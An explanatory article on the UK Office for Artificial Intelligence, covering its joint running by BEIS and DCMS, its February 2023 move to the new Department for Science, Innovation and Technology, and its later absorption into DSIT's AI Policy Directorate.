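# The Transfer of the UK Office for Artificial Intelligence to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February 2023

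## What was the Office for AI, and how did two departments run it?

The Office for Artificial Intelligence (Office for AI) was a small team of civil servants that coordinated the British government's AI policy from 2018. Until early 2023 it belonged to two departments at once, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). In February 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and moved the Office there. DSIT later merged the team into its AI Policy Directorate, according to the government's web page *Office for Artificial Intelligence*, and the old name fell out of use.

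A department is roughly what most other countries call a ministry. It has its own budget and is led by a secretary of state, a politician who normally sits in the Cabinet and answers to Parliament for the department's work. Junior ministers take on parts of that work. The permanent staff are civil servants, who stay on when governments change. A director is a senior civil servant who usually oversees several teams, and a deputy director, one grade lower, usually runs one of them. When a prime minister creates, merges, splits or abolishes departments, or moves work between them, officials call it a machinery-of-government change. Two departments can set up a joint unit without such a change by sharing a team that reports to officials and ministers in both.

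### From industrial strategy to AI strategy

The Office began as part of an economic plan. In November 2017 Theresa May's government set out an industrial strategy, largely to remedy Britain's weak productivity. The *Industrial strategy white paper*, a formal statement of policy, named four "Grand Challenges" in which ministers thought the country could lead: AI and data, clean growth, the future of mobility and the ageing society. A month earlier the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti had published an independent review of how to grow the British AI industry, and ministers took up its recommendations.

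DCMS and BEIS recruited for the new Office together. In early 2018, Computer Weekly's *Government bulks up on AI personnel* reported that they wanted a deputy director to head it, on a salary between £65,000 and £80,000. Deputy director is the lowest grade of the senior civil service, so the head of the Office ranked below the directors in both departments. Sana Khareghani, a civil servant and computer scientist, got the job in May. Research Professional News' *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (2018) reported that her first tasks were to draw up an implementation plan for each section of the AI Sector Deal and to decide how to measure progress.

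The deal was an agreement between government, industry and universities, published that April. Greg Clark, the business secretary, and Matt Hancock, the digital and culture secretary, signed its foreword with Hall and Pesenti. It promised up to £950 million of support for AI, of which up to £603 million was new money and the rest came from existing budgets. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* describes the Office as "a delivery body" that would carry out the deal and the government's wider AI strategy. The Office would also support a new AI Council, a committee of outside experts from business and universities. A separate Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise on ethics.

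The Office's early work was a mix of small projects and brokering between organisations. With the funding agency Innovate UK and the Open Data Institute, it backed three pilots of "data trusts", in which an independent steward decides who may use pooled data. The pilots covered public services in Greenwich, the illegal wildlife trade and food waste. The Office also wrote a guide to AI for public bodies with the Government Digital Service, and sent an official to the World Economic Forum's centre in San Francisco to help draft guidelines for governments that buy AI systems. Some results were modest. The Sector Deal had set a target of 200 students a year for a new industry-funded Masters programme, but Amanda Solloway (2020), then science minister at BEIS, reported "over 70" new places by August 2020 in a letter to a House of Lords committee. She also described the Office's role as coordinating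 AI policy thinking across government, which is different from delivering the Sector Deal.

Until 2021 the Office's formal remit was to oversee the AI and Data Grand Challenge. IAB UK's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* lists the three headings under which the Office sorted its work: society (ethics, governance, the future of work), demand and uptake, and foundations such as skills, data and investment. In September 2021 the government published a ten-year National AI Strategy, which the Office became responsible for overseeing. *Algorithm*, a promotional brochure from the Office that year, gives the strategy's aims as planning for the long-term needs of AI research and business, spreading the benefits across all sectors and regions, and getting the governance of the technology right. Officials were to publish a white paper on regulating AI within six months.

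### Two directors and two secretaries of state

The back of the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) gives street addresses for the Office at both departments that ran it, BEIS in Victoria Street and DCMS in Parliament Street. It also identifies Rannia Leontaridi as director of "Business Growth at BEIS and the Office for AI", so on the BEIS side the Office was one part of a larger portfolio.

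DCMS also had a director over the Office. In October 2020 Lorna Gratton, the department's director of digital and technology policy, stood in for Khareghani before the House of Lords Liaison Committee. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords' original inquiry into AI, called her "co-head" of the Office, and she did not correct him (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). By then, it seems, a deputy director ran the team day to day under a director in each department.

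The minister George Freeman confirmed most of this on 13 January 2022, answering for BEIS. An MP had asked what the Office's budget would be for the financial year 2022-23, which budget the money would come from, and what BEIS was doing to fund AI in the longer term. In the copy of the exchange on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2022), Freeman described the Office as a joint unit, "reporting to directors in both BEIS and DCMS" and accountable to both secretaries of state. He gave no figure for its budget, saying that departmental business planning would settle it. That planning was still under way less than three months before the financial year began. He also did not say which department's budget would pay. The only large sum he mentioned was a rise in public research spending to £20 billion a year by 2024-25, which was for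 British research as a whole.

The AI Council's minutes give a better idea of who spoke for the unit. At the meeting of 28 April 2022, the senior officials all came from DCMS. The minutes list the secretariat as Blake Bower, director for digital and tech policy; Lizzie Greenhalgh, deputy director for digital regulation and AI; and three staff from the Office itself, with nobody from BEIS (AI Council, 2022). Greenhalgh and the head of AI governance led the discussion of the regulation white paper.

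Five months later, officials from both departments attended the Council's meeting of 27 September. Gemma Peck of BEIS, whose title was "Director, Business Growth and OAI", opened it with the priorities of Liz Truss's government, then three weeks old, and a £500 million fund to increase investment in growing science and technology firms. Greenhalgh then presented the proposals for regulation, and Jill Carman, the Office's deputy head, reported on the National AI Strategy. AI Council (2022) lists Greenhalgh among the attendees as a DCMS official, deputy director for regulation and AI, but later in the minutes as "Deputy Director for the Office for AI". Apparently she was both, as one might expect in a joint unit, but this can't have made the arrangement easier for outsiders to follow.

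The minutes of the two meetings suggest a division of labour in which BEIS spoke about growth and investment, DCMS spoke about regulation, and the Office's own staff looked after the strategy. Two meetings are limited evidence, however, and no BEIS director attended in April, perhaps only because of a scheduling conflict. Neither attendance list includes anyone with the title of head of the Office.

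### What joint control offered and what it cost

Ministers defended spreading AI policy across government. At the October 2020 hearing, a committee member asked whether there should be a dedicated minister for AI. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister at DCMS, argued against it because other departments may "slightly disengage" if one person in one department is responsible for everything. She said she had seen this as a health minister, when officials drafted a strategy for carers that left out children in school and carers on benefits because nobody outside the health department had worked on it. Seven ministers signed the final version. Clement-Jones called hers the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister he had yet heard.

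It is a decent argument, but it supports something broader than the Office. Dinenage was explaining why many departments should be involved in AI, and they could have been involved whether the central team sat in one department or two. She also attached a condition, that "we all get on with each other", as she and Solloway luckily did. Both had left those posts before Freeman gave his answer. Gratton claimed more narrowly that the Office gave officials elsewhere in government a focal point, so they knew where to go, but one department could have hosted a focal point just as well.

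The best case for sharing the Office between BEIS and DCMS, inferred from what it did, is that its work needed both departments. BEIS held industrial strategy and research funding, and DCMS held data policy and much of digital regulation. The Office worked with the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, on fellowships and skills, and it linked the AI Council to the National Data Strategy that DCMS was writing. Having a director in each department presumably made this work easier. Dinenage, Solloway and Freeman did not give this as the reason for the arrangement.

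The arrangement had drawbacks. Freeman himself said there were two reporting lines, and the Lords had worried from the beginning about who was in charge. In 2018 their AI committee recommended making clear who was responsible "around the Cabinet table" for AI policy. BEIS's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) answers that group of recommendations with three paragraphs about the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and names no minister. In their follow-up report, the Lords asked for "more and better coordination" that would "start at the top", with a Cabinet committee to set direction. Ministers replied in DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that responsibility was "split across ministers" in DCMS and BEIS, with the Government Digital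 Service in charge of the use of AI inside government, and that sharing responsibility was a strength. They deferred the question of a Cabinet committee to the coming strategy.

Even Solloway, one of the two ministers in charge of AI policy, told the Lords she had asked for a grid showing which part of government did what on AI because she was "not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally". The grid also covered the Cabinet Office and others, so merging the Office's two parent departments would have simplified only part of it.

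The joint structure may have had two other drawbacks, though both are inferences. Freeman's reference to departmental planning suggests that BEIS and DCMS each had to find a share of the Office's money, but one of them may have held all of it. Joint approval may also have caused delays, since a paper that needs approval from two directors and two secretaries of state will usually take longer than one that needs approval from one of each. The white paper on regulation missed its six-month deadline in March 2022, and at the end of April officials were still asking the AI Council for views on the scope of the framework. But the minutes contain no complaint about the joint structure, and regulating AI was hard enough that a single department might also have been late.

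### Size and budget before 2023

Neither department appears to have published a headcount or a running budget for the Office in these years. The closest thing to a staff number is the credits page of *Algorithm*, where the Office thanked its own people by name, 18 in all, including Khareghani. The list has no job titles and does not distinguish full-time staff from part-timers or secondees, so it is only a rough guide to the Office's size. The staff also changed over time. One of the 18, Iarla Kilbane-Dawe, was a deputy head responsible for international policy, the AI Council and engagement, according to his OECD profile, *Iarla Kilbane-Dawe*. By September 2022 Carman was attending the Council as deputy head, and none of the three officials whom the secretariat listed under the Office that day had been on the 2021 list.

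The large sums associated with the Office were not its budget. The £950 million was for the whole Sector Deal. The government's grant statistics for 2020-21 include an "Office of Artificial Intelligence 2021 Grant", but that money was for university places. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that when an MP asked in 2023 how effective the grant had been, the minister Paul Scully replied by describing the industry-funded Masters programme. The government had given figures for neighbouring schemes, with £9 million for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and £10 million for a fund to help regulators deal with new technology.

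If all 18 people in the brochure had earned £80,000, the top of the range that DCMS and BEIS advertised for the head of the Office in 2018, their salaries would have totalled £1.44 million a year. That is a crude upper limit on the pay bill, since most of them must have earned a good deal less.

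## What did the government change in February 2023, and how was the Office moved?

On 7 February 2023 Sunak broke up BEIS, one of the Office's two parent departments, and moved most of the digital staff out of the other, DCMS. Dunton reported in *Sunak breaks up BEIS and ‘refocuses’ DCMS* (2023) that Theresa May had formed BEIS in 2016 by merging the business and energy ministries, and had also created the Department for International Trade, which Sunak now scrapped.

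The government reorganised three departments into four. Energy policy moved to its own department, and BEIS's business teams joined the trade officials in a new Department for Business and Trade. BEIS's science and research teams moved to DSIT, as did the DCMS teams responsible for telecoms, data, cyber security and other digital policy. DCMS kept culture, media and sport. DSIT also received two small units from the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister: the Geospatial Commission, which works on location data, and the Office for Science and Technology Strategy.

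Michelle Donelan, until then the secretary of state at DCMS, took charge of DSIT. Sarah Munby, the top official at BEIS, became DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. This gave the Office some continuity, since it had answered to Donelan and one other secretary of state and now answered only to her.

### The reasons for the new department

The UK Government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), a policy paper published the same day with a foreword by Sunak, sets out the official case. It lists five developments that required a response from government, including the war in Ukraine and Britain's return to running its own trade policy. DSIT was a response to the "increasingly central role played by science and technology" in the world economy and daily life. As evidence of this role, the government cited the "significant expansion" of DCMS's digital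 side and the creation of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research. This implied that digital policy had become too large for a department that was also responsible for museums and football.

The other argument was about getting research into use. The government wanted a "golden thread" from basic science to innovations that change lives, and Sunak wrote in the foreword of people turning ideas into companies, products and services. In his written statement to Parliament, Sunak (2023) said that a single department would turn scientific and technical innovations into practical solutions. He tied the reorganisation to his five priorities as prime minister, which were to halve inflation, grow the economy, reduce debt, cut hospital waiting lists and stop small boats from crossing the Channel. DSIT was clearly connected to growth, but less closely to the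 other four.

These are reasonable motives, but the paper offers little evidence for them. It gives no example of a policy that failed because science and digital policy were in different departments, no estimate of the reorganisation's cost and no test of whether it had worked. The government conceded that the existing departments had "already been responding" to the developments on its list, but argued that the pressure from them would grow and that the right teams should be in the right places before it did.

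The paper does not mention the Office for AI. It mentions AI once, in the fifth of DSIT's six priorities, which was to deliver "key legislative and regulatory reforms". That priority includes two bills, one on data protection and one on digital markets, and "our pro-innovation approach to regulating AI". The Office was probably left out because the paper lists public bodies and agencies for each department, and the Office was a team of civil servants rather than either of these. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which also moved, is missing too.

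The government gave reasons for creating DSIT but none for putting the Office in it. In DCMS, the Office belonged to digital policy, almost all of which moved to DSIT. In BEIS, it had come under a director for business growth, and the business parts of BEIS went to the Department for Business and Trade, which made the Office's move to DSIT less automatic. Sunak could in principle have kept the Office as a joint unit of the two new departments. Nobody seems to have proposed this in public, and the government did not explain why it preferred a single department.

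Three days later Donelan visited a medical research institute in Oxfordshire, and DSIT's *Science, innovation and technology takes top seat at Cabinet table* (2023) stated that the new department brought responsibility for the "5 technologies of tomorrow under one roof for the first time". These were quantum technology, AI, engineering biology, semiconductors and future telecoms. The release also included life sciences and green technologies, although Sunak had just given net zero to a different department.

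The "one roof" argument was a good one for AI, and stronger than the release made it seem. Two departments had jointly run the Office, the government's main AI policy team, for five years, so there was a division to end. But the release does not mention the Office or the two departments. It includes AI only as one item in a list, and what DSIT said about AI applied equally to semiconductors.

Sunak came closer to giving a reason specific to AI on 14 March, in a written statement recorded in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The statement set out which departments would sponsor various regulators and public bodies, meaning oversee them on the government's behalf. Five weeks earlier, the founding paper had kept the communications regulator Ofcom at DCMS and put the Copyright Tribunal under the Department for Business and Trade. It had not assigned the Information Commissioner's Office,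 the data protection regulator, to any department. Sunak now assigned all three to DSIT.

Sunak moved the Information Commissioner's Office so that DSIT's secretary of state could deliver an "innovative and effective approach" to the use of personal data. He described this as part of Britain's approach to data protection, "including on artificial intelligence policy and regulation". He was writing about a regulator and mentioned AI only in passing, but his reasoning would also apply to the Office for Artificial Intelligence. If one minister should be responsible for both AI policy and the regulator that polices the use of personal data, the officials who write AI policy should work for that minister. Sunak seems to have assumed by then that they already did.

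### Why the move has several dates

In the founding paper, the government said that the changes would "take effect immediately" but that the full transition would take months. Both statements were true of the Office, because Sunak could transfer ministerial responsibility for it in a day but could not move its staff, contracts and accounts that quickly.

Ministerial responsibility moves quickly because much of it does not depend on statute. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Secretaries of State for Energy Security* (2023), which covers all four departments, explains the distinction. Some acts of Parliament give a power to a particular secretary of state by title, and only a change in the law can transfer it. Other responsibilities move "by entrustment", which in practice means the prime minister assigns them to another minister. The Office coordinated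 a strategy and drafted policy, which seems to have needed no statutory powers, so Donelan could direct it as DSIT's secretary of state from her first day.

Seven weeks later the Office was still moving between departments. On 29 March it published a privacy notice for people who answered its survey on the government's proposals for regulating AI. Officials described the Office in the body of the notice as "a unit within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology", but wrote in a note at the top that it was "in the process of transitioning" to DSIT from DCMS. DCMS would remain the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the respondents' personal data, until the transfer of functions was complete. Anyone with a complaint had to write to the data protection officer at DCMS.

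The legal transfer came in a transfer of functions order, which moves ministers' powers, property and liabilities from one department to another. The King made the order, whose long title begins *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), on 4 April. Ministers laid it before Parliament on 13 April, and it came into force on 3 May. The statutory powers it moved to DSIT cover matters such as protecting telecoms networks along new railway lines and sharing data between public bodies, and none of them relate to AI.

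Two other provisions mattered more to a unit like the Office. On 3 May, the order made DSIT's secretary of state a "corporation sole", a legal person that continues when one minister replaces another and can own property or sign contracts in its own name. The order also transferred the property, rights and liabilities that went with the work, including work that ministers had already moved by entrustment. The Office's contracts and other obligations presumably passed to DSIT that day, which would explain why DCMS was still the data controller at the end of March.

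The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero expected the order to have no significant impact on the public sector and thought it needed no formal monitoring or review. That was reasonable for an order that only formalised decisions already made, but it left the legal side of the reorganisation with no check on the results. The memorandum's contact for queries still had a BEIS email address.

Transferring the staff took longer still. On 22 May Matt Hancock, the former digital and culture secretary, asked how many people had come to DSIT from each of its predecessors. Freeman (2023), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, replied on 30 May that the department was "completing the transfer" of around 935 staff from BEIS and around 800 from DCMS. The numbers could still change before the "legal transfer date" in mid-June. They excluded Building Digital UK, the broadband agency,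 whose staff kept the same employer. In June the civil service press reported the answer, and Trendall (2023), in *DSIT made up of 800 DCMS staffers and 935 from BEIS*, described the new department as fairly evenly divided between its predecessors.

DCMS's *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 31 March 2023* (2023) says the department lost around half of its staff in the reorganisation, including most of its Digital and Media Group. Freeman's figures are not broken down by team, so they do not show how many people moved with the Office or which department had employed them.

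BEIS and DCMS contributed much less equally to DSIT's spending than to its staff. DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) reconstructs what the department and its public bodies would have spent in 2022–23 had they existed for the whole year. Of about £11.2 billion in net expenditure, £10.8 billion came from BEIS and only £289 million from DCMS. DCMS supplied 46 per cent of the staff from the two departments but under 3 per cent of the group's spending, mainly because UK Research and Innovation, which spent £9.5 billion that year, had belonged to BEIS. The Office came from the policy-making side of the merger, which had many officials but relatively little money.

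### Two sets of books

Accounting dates differ again, because Parliament votes money to departments a year at a time. Each department has an accounting officer, normally the permanent secretary, who answers personally to Parliament for how it spends that money. DSIT (2025) dates its permanent secretary's appointment as accounting officer to 7 February 2023. But Sunak told Parliament that day that the old departments' accounting officers would keep formal responsibility for the work they were giving up until Parliament approved the 2023–24 spending plans and the related legislation. In the meantime, the officials would settle who was responsible for what in an exchange of letters.

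Accounting officer responsibility for the largest public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the UK Space Agency, passed to DSIT on 1 April 2023, the first day of the new financial year, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology Departmental Overview 2022-23* (2023). The auditors give no such date for the Office, which was far too small to have its own entry.

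DSIT produced no accounts for 2022–23. DCMS reported on all its former responsibilities for the full year, on the grounds that the change had come so close to the year's end. It therefore counted the AI regulation white paper of March 2023 among its own achievements, although Donelan and the Office's officials were by then working under DSIT's name.

A year later, the accounts reversed this. Under the rules for mergers within government, DSIT had to restate earlier years as if it had always existed. Accountants assigned income and costs to the new departments by cost centre, the code a team uses to record its spending, and divided shared costs by other measures, such as the proportion of staff who had moved. The old BEIS ledger stayed open until about November 2023. So DSIT's accounts contain a balance sheet for March 2022, eleven months before Sunak created the department, and DCMS's accounts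 contain work that officials did after they had left. Neither is an error, but a reader comparing the two sets of accounts can easily count the same money twice or mistake a restated figure for a record of what DSIT actually ran.

The dates can appear to contradict each other, as they do for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Minutes published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) record that its executive director, Felicity Burch, told its advisory board on 7 March 2023 that it had moved to DSIT and was still working with the Office on the white paper. But when an MP asked in 2025 how many staff the Centre had at the end of March 2023, Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, replied for DSIT that it was "still part of" DCMS at that date, so the figure was not DSIT's to give. The MP then asked DCMS, and eight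 days later Murray, the same minister, replied that the Centre had 29.9 full-time equivalent staff.

Burch and Murray were both right. Burch was telling her board which department the Centre now worked for, while Murray was answering about staff records, and the staff did not legally change employer until June. The Office was in much the same position that spring, so anyone looking for its March 2023 headcount would presumably have to ask DCMS as well.

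### Which department did the Office leave?

It is unclear why the Office's privacy notice mentions only DCMS as the Office's former home. Freeman had called the Office a joint unit of BEIS and DCMS in the January 2022 answer on Parallel Parliament, and that September a BEIS director still had the Office in her job title. DSIT's accounts for 2023–24 similarly list AI among the directorates "previously held by DCMS" that transferred on 3 May.

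Neither document is strong evidence that BEIS had dropped out. The notice covers one survey on regulation, which was the part of the work that DCMS led, and officials had to identify the department that controlled the survey data. They also seem to have adapted an older DCMS text in a hurry, because the legal basis they gave for collecting people's views on AI regulation was the department's responsibility for "addressing disinformation online". The remark about AI in the accounts comes from a passage on what DSIT received from DCMS, and the passage on BEIS doesn't list directorates.

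BEIS may have given up its share of the Office before the reorganisation, in the autumn or winter of 2022. Alternatively, DCMS may have employed the Office's staff all along, with BEIS contributing a director's oversight and perhaps some money. In that case, "transitioning" from DCMS was an accurate description, because there were no BEIS employees to move. The Office's last known deputy director before the move was a DCMS official, which slightly favours the second explanation but does not rule out the first. The transfer order does not resolve the question, because it moved property and liabilities from both departments and could do so without anyone establishing which department had held what.

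BEIS was involved until at least 27 September 2022, when its director attended the meeting. Its involvement is very unlikely to have continued, except in the accounts, after the department was broken up on 7 February 2023. The founding paper, the memorandum to the order and the privacy notice give no end date, so the exact date remains uncertain.

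## Did the Office gain standing or resources after the move?

AI policy as a whole gained standing and resources in the year after the move, but most of the gains went to newer teams, and by February 2024 DSIT had stopped using the Office's name. The Office's own position is harder to judge because DSIT appears never to have published the Office's headcount or running costs.

### One secretary of state and a minister for AI

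From 7 February 2023 the Office answered to one secretary of state instead of two. On 7 March Sunak appointed Viscount Camrose minister for AI and intellectual property, the first minister with AI in the job title. The role was close to that of the dedicated AI minister Dinenage had argued against in 2020, but it also covered patents and copyright. Camrose was a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the lowest rank of minister, and sat in the House of Lords, so a colleague had to answer MPs' questions about AI.

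Much else stayed the same. Like Donelan, Blake Bower moved from DCMS. He had been its director for digital and tech policy in 2022 and had the same title at DSIT when he attended a meeting on 26 April 2023, according to minutes published by the AI Council (2023). Directors reported to directors general, who each oversaw a large group of policy areas. The National Audit Office found that in November 2023 digital and tech policy was one of six areas under one director general, and AI was not listed separately.

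The move removed one of the Office's two chains of command. The Office presumably stayed under Bower, so the remaining chain was as long as before, with a director, a director general and a permanent secretary between the Office's head and Donelan.

After the move, the Office still had no senior official working solely for it. Its head in the spring of 2023 was Sam Cannicott, a deputy director who had come from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott*, a profile apparently from that spring, describes him as leading the Office while also covering "wider digital regulation policy". Greenhalgh had combined much the same jobs at DCMS.

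### The white paper and what followed it

The Office's main product after the move was the white paper on AI regulation of 29 March 2023. According to Donelan's statement in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024), existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply the white paper's five principles in their own fields. A central function in government would keep the regulators consistent and look for gaps.

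DSIT can take only limited credit for the paper. Officials had been discussing its scope with the AI Council eleven months earlier, and DSIT was seven weeks old when the paper came out. Camrose described it as the main achievement "before I took on the role" in evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). Having one secretary of state may have sped up the final approvals, but neither he nor Donelan seems to have claimed this.

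Implementation of the white paper is a better test of the new arrangement because DSIT was responsible for it from the start, and progress was slow. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) heard from regulators in November 2023, eight months after the white paper was published. The regulators did not seem to know what was happening with the central teams that were supposed to help them. Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom was unsure what "shape that will take", and Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office said regulators were keen to see progress.

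By then DSIT had set up the first of these teams, the central AI risk function, which would keep a register of AI risks. Greenhalgh, who had become deputy director for AI regulation, could not tell the committee the team's budget and offered to write with the details. The team had ten officials in February 2024, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament.

The government had also said in the white paper that it expected to require regulators by law to "have due regard" to the principles. In December 2023 Donelan told MPs that no bill was planned for that session of Parliament, arguing that ministers needed to understand the risks better before they legislated. This was a policy choice rather than a sign that the Office lacked influence, but it left the Office's main proposal without legal force.

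### The Foundation Model Taskforce

Camrose told the Lords that one reason for the government's change of emphasis after March was that much of its effort had gone into a new taskforce and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November.

The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its review of foreign and security policy. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that are trained on huge amounts of data and can be used for many tasks. On 24 April, Sunak and Donelan gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. The Office had always reported to directors, but the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* states that the taskforce would "report directly to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary" and compares it to the Covid-era Vaccine Taskforce.

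Two days later the taskforce's first head briefed the AI Council. The minutes identify this official only by job title, as DSIT's head of digital regulation, and list the Office's head of AI regulation separately. This suggests that the government put its most prominent new AI project under someone outside the Office.

The two teams were closer than the minutes suggest. According to the Centre for Science and Policy profile, Cannicott's team was helping to set up the taskforce. He covered digital regulation as well as AI, so the taskforce's first head may have worked for him or been Cannicott himself. The Office probably did some of the early taskforce work and then lost it.

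In June, Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* quotes Sunak describing him as "empowered with authority and agility". The taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, began hiring specialists of a kind the Office had never had. According to an answer to an MP's question on Parallel Parliament, the department had 14 AI researchers, all of them in the taskforce.

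In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told the chair of the Lords committee on 2 November that the taskforce was becoming a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. Like the taskforce, the institute reported at a senior level, and Camrose later told Parliament that it reported directly to the secretary of state.

The policy teams did regain some work. The institute kept the taskforce's safety research, but Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capability, would stay in DSIT as policy functions. By the end of the month Cannicott, the last known head of the Office, was introducing himself as the deputy director for AI capability, so he had apparently taken on part of this work.

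### The end of the AI Council and of the Office's name

The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, with the Office still acting as its secretariat. Bower told members that DSIT would replace the Council with a looser group of outside experts, whom it would consult on AI and other technologies as needed. Chloe Smith, standing in as secretary of state during Donelan's maternity leave, thanked the members for four years' work.

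The official reason, in the UK government's *AI Council* (2023), was that members' terms were ending. This does not explain why ministers did not replace them. Camrose told the Lords in November that the Council met quarterly, so officials were "always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the previous one", and that this was too slow for AI.

The committee's chair suggested a less flattering explanation, that ministers had closed the Council because it failed to alert them to large language models. Wendy Hall, a Council member, had already disputed this account and told the committee that the Council wrote to the relevant minister in 2022. Camrose also rejected it, and Greenhalgh credited the Council with helping to prompt the taskforce. Whatever the reason for the closure, the Office lost one of its oldest jobs and a committee of senior outsiders devoted to its subject. The new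 pool of advisers served the whole department.

The minutes of that June meeting still list the secretariat and the head of AI institutions and partnerships under "Office for AI". When Greenhalgh and Cannicott appeared before the Lords on 28 November, the witness list placed both in the AI Policy Directorate. DSIT therefore absorbed the Office at some point in those five months. There may have been no exact date, because the National Audit Office found in November that the department had still not settled its internal structure.

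On 6 February 2024, nearly a year after Sunak created DSIT, Donelan told Parliament that the department would "no longer maintain the branding of a separate 'Office for AI'", because AI had become central to the work of DSIT and of government. She described the directorate as newly established, although it was at least ten weeks old. The word "branding" suggests that the Office had been little more than a label for some time.

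This was probably a promotion for AI policy. A directorate normally has its own director, whereas the Office had shared Bower with the rest of digital policy. At least two deputy directors now worked on AI; previously, Cannicott had covered both AI and digital regulation. However, AI policy no longer had a separate unit with a name that outsiders knew, the "focal point" that Gratton had valued in 2020.

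DSIT's most senior AI post rose another grade two and a half years after the move. In August 2025 the department appointed Ollie Ilott as its interim director general for AI, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. He had been a founding director of the AI Safety Institute, which had since been renamed the AI Security Institute.

### How many people worked on AI?

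The first useful staffing figure comes from December 2023. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Graham Stringer asked how many people at DSIT worked on AI. Donelan said the number was "expanding by the minute" and passed the question to Munby, her permanent secretary. Munby estimated that about 120 of the department's staff of a little over 2,000 were in dedicated AI teams, which is just under 6 per cent. She put the share of resources at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition, because other teams, such as online safety, also spent a lot of time on AI.

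Less than ten weeks later, on 19 February 2024, the minister Saqib Bhatti gave a higher figure of "roughly 200 officials" for the AI Policy Directorate and the AI Safety Institute combined. In the same answer, he put the central risk function at ten.

Munby's and Bhatti's figures are not comparable enough to give a growth rate. Bhatti counted staff in two named organisations, but Munby did not say which teams she included. Munby may have left out some of the institute's specialists, or included the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was separate from both of Bhatti's organisations. If the two counts did cover the same teams, the number of AI staff rose by two-thirds over one winter. Some of that rise may be real, since the institute was recruiting.

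These figures are even less useful as a measure of the Office. By December DSIT had merged the Office into the directorate, and Bhatti's figure includes an institute that tested AI models, which had never been the Office's job. There is also no good earlier figure to compare them with. The nearest is the list of 18 names in the Office's 2021 brochure, but a comparison with 200 would be between one small team and two organisations that did far more.

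The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is a fairer comparison, because it made the same move and ministers later gave figures for its staff. It had 29.9 full-time equivalent staff in March 2023 and about 32.9 a year later, Murray told Parliament, an increase of three, or 10 per cent. By March 2024, DSIT had renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

The Centre gained only three staff after moving into DSIT, which suggests that joining the department was not enough by itself to make a small team that worked on AI grow much. This is only one case, and the Centre may have lost people to faster-growing teams nearby, as it had lost Cannicott to the Office.

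### Large programmes and a small running budget

The large sums that ministers announced for AI in these months were not the Office's resources. The March 2023 Budget included about £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, a machine capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and for a shared computing facility called the AI Research Resource. The taskforce's £100 million followed in April. Camrose told the Lords that the government had added another £500 million for computing that November.

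Camrose also put the AI Safety Institute's budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in all, provided it kept proving its worth. In February 2024 Donelan announced over £100 million more. Most of it was for research, including £80 million for nine new research hubs and £9 million for a partnership with the United States. Only £10 million was for putting the white paper into practice, by helping regulators build their own expertise.

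None of these sums was the Office's running budget. The taskforce's first £100 million was about 70 times the highest plausible pay bill for the Office in 2021. Camrose said the institute spent its money mainly on people, so programme money could pay for staff, but it paid for the institute's staff and outside experts rather than the Office's staff.

DSIT's overall budget also gives little sign of extra money for its policy teams. The National Audit Office separates capital spending, which includes most research funding, from the day-to-day budget that pays for administration. Planned capital spending rose from £10.4 billion in 2022–23 to £13.1 billion in 2023–24, while the day-to-day budget went from £0.4 billion to £0.3 billion. The 2022–23 figures are estimates and all the figures are heavily rounded, so the day-to-day budget may not have been cut. But the new department is unlikely to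 have had much spare money for officials, and any large increase for AI policy probably came from other teams' budgets.

### Would the growth have happened anyway?

Most of any gain in standing or resources would probably have happened without the move. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, ten weeks before Sunak created DSIT, so comparing AI policy before and after February 2023 cannot separate the effects of the two events. Ministers themselves pointed to the technology. The foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and admits to surprise at the speed of progress. Sputnik was the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into spending heavily on science.

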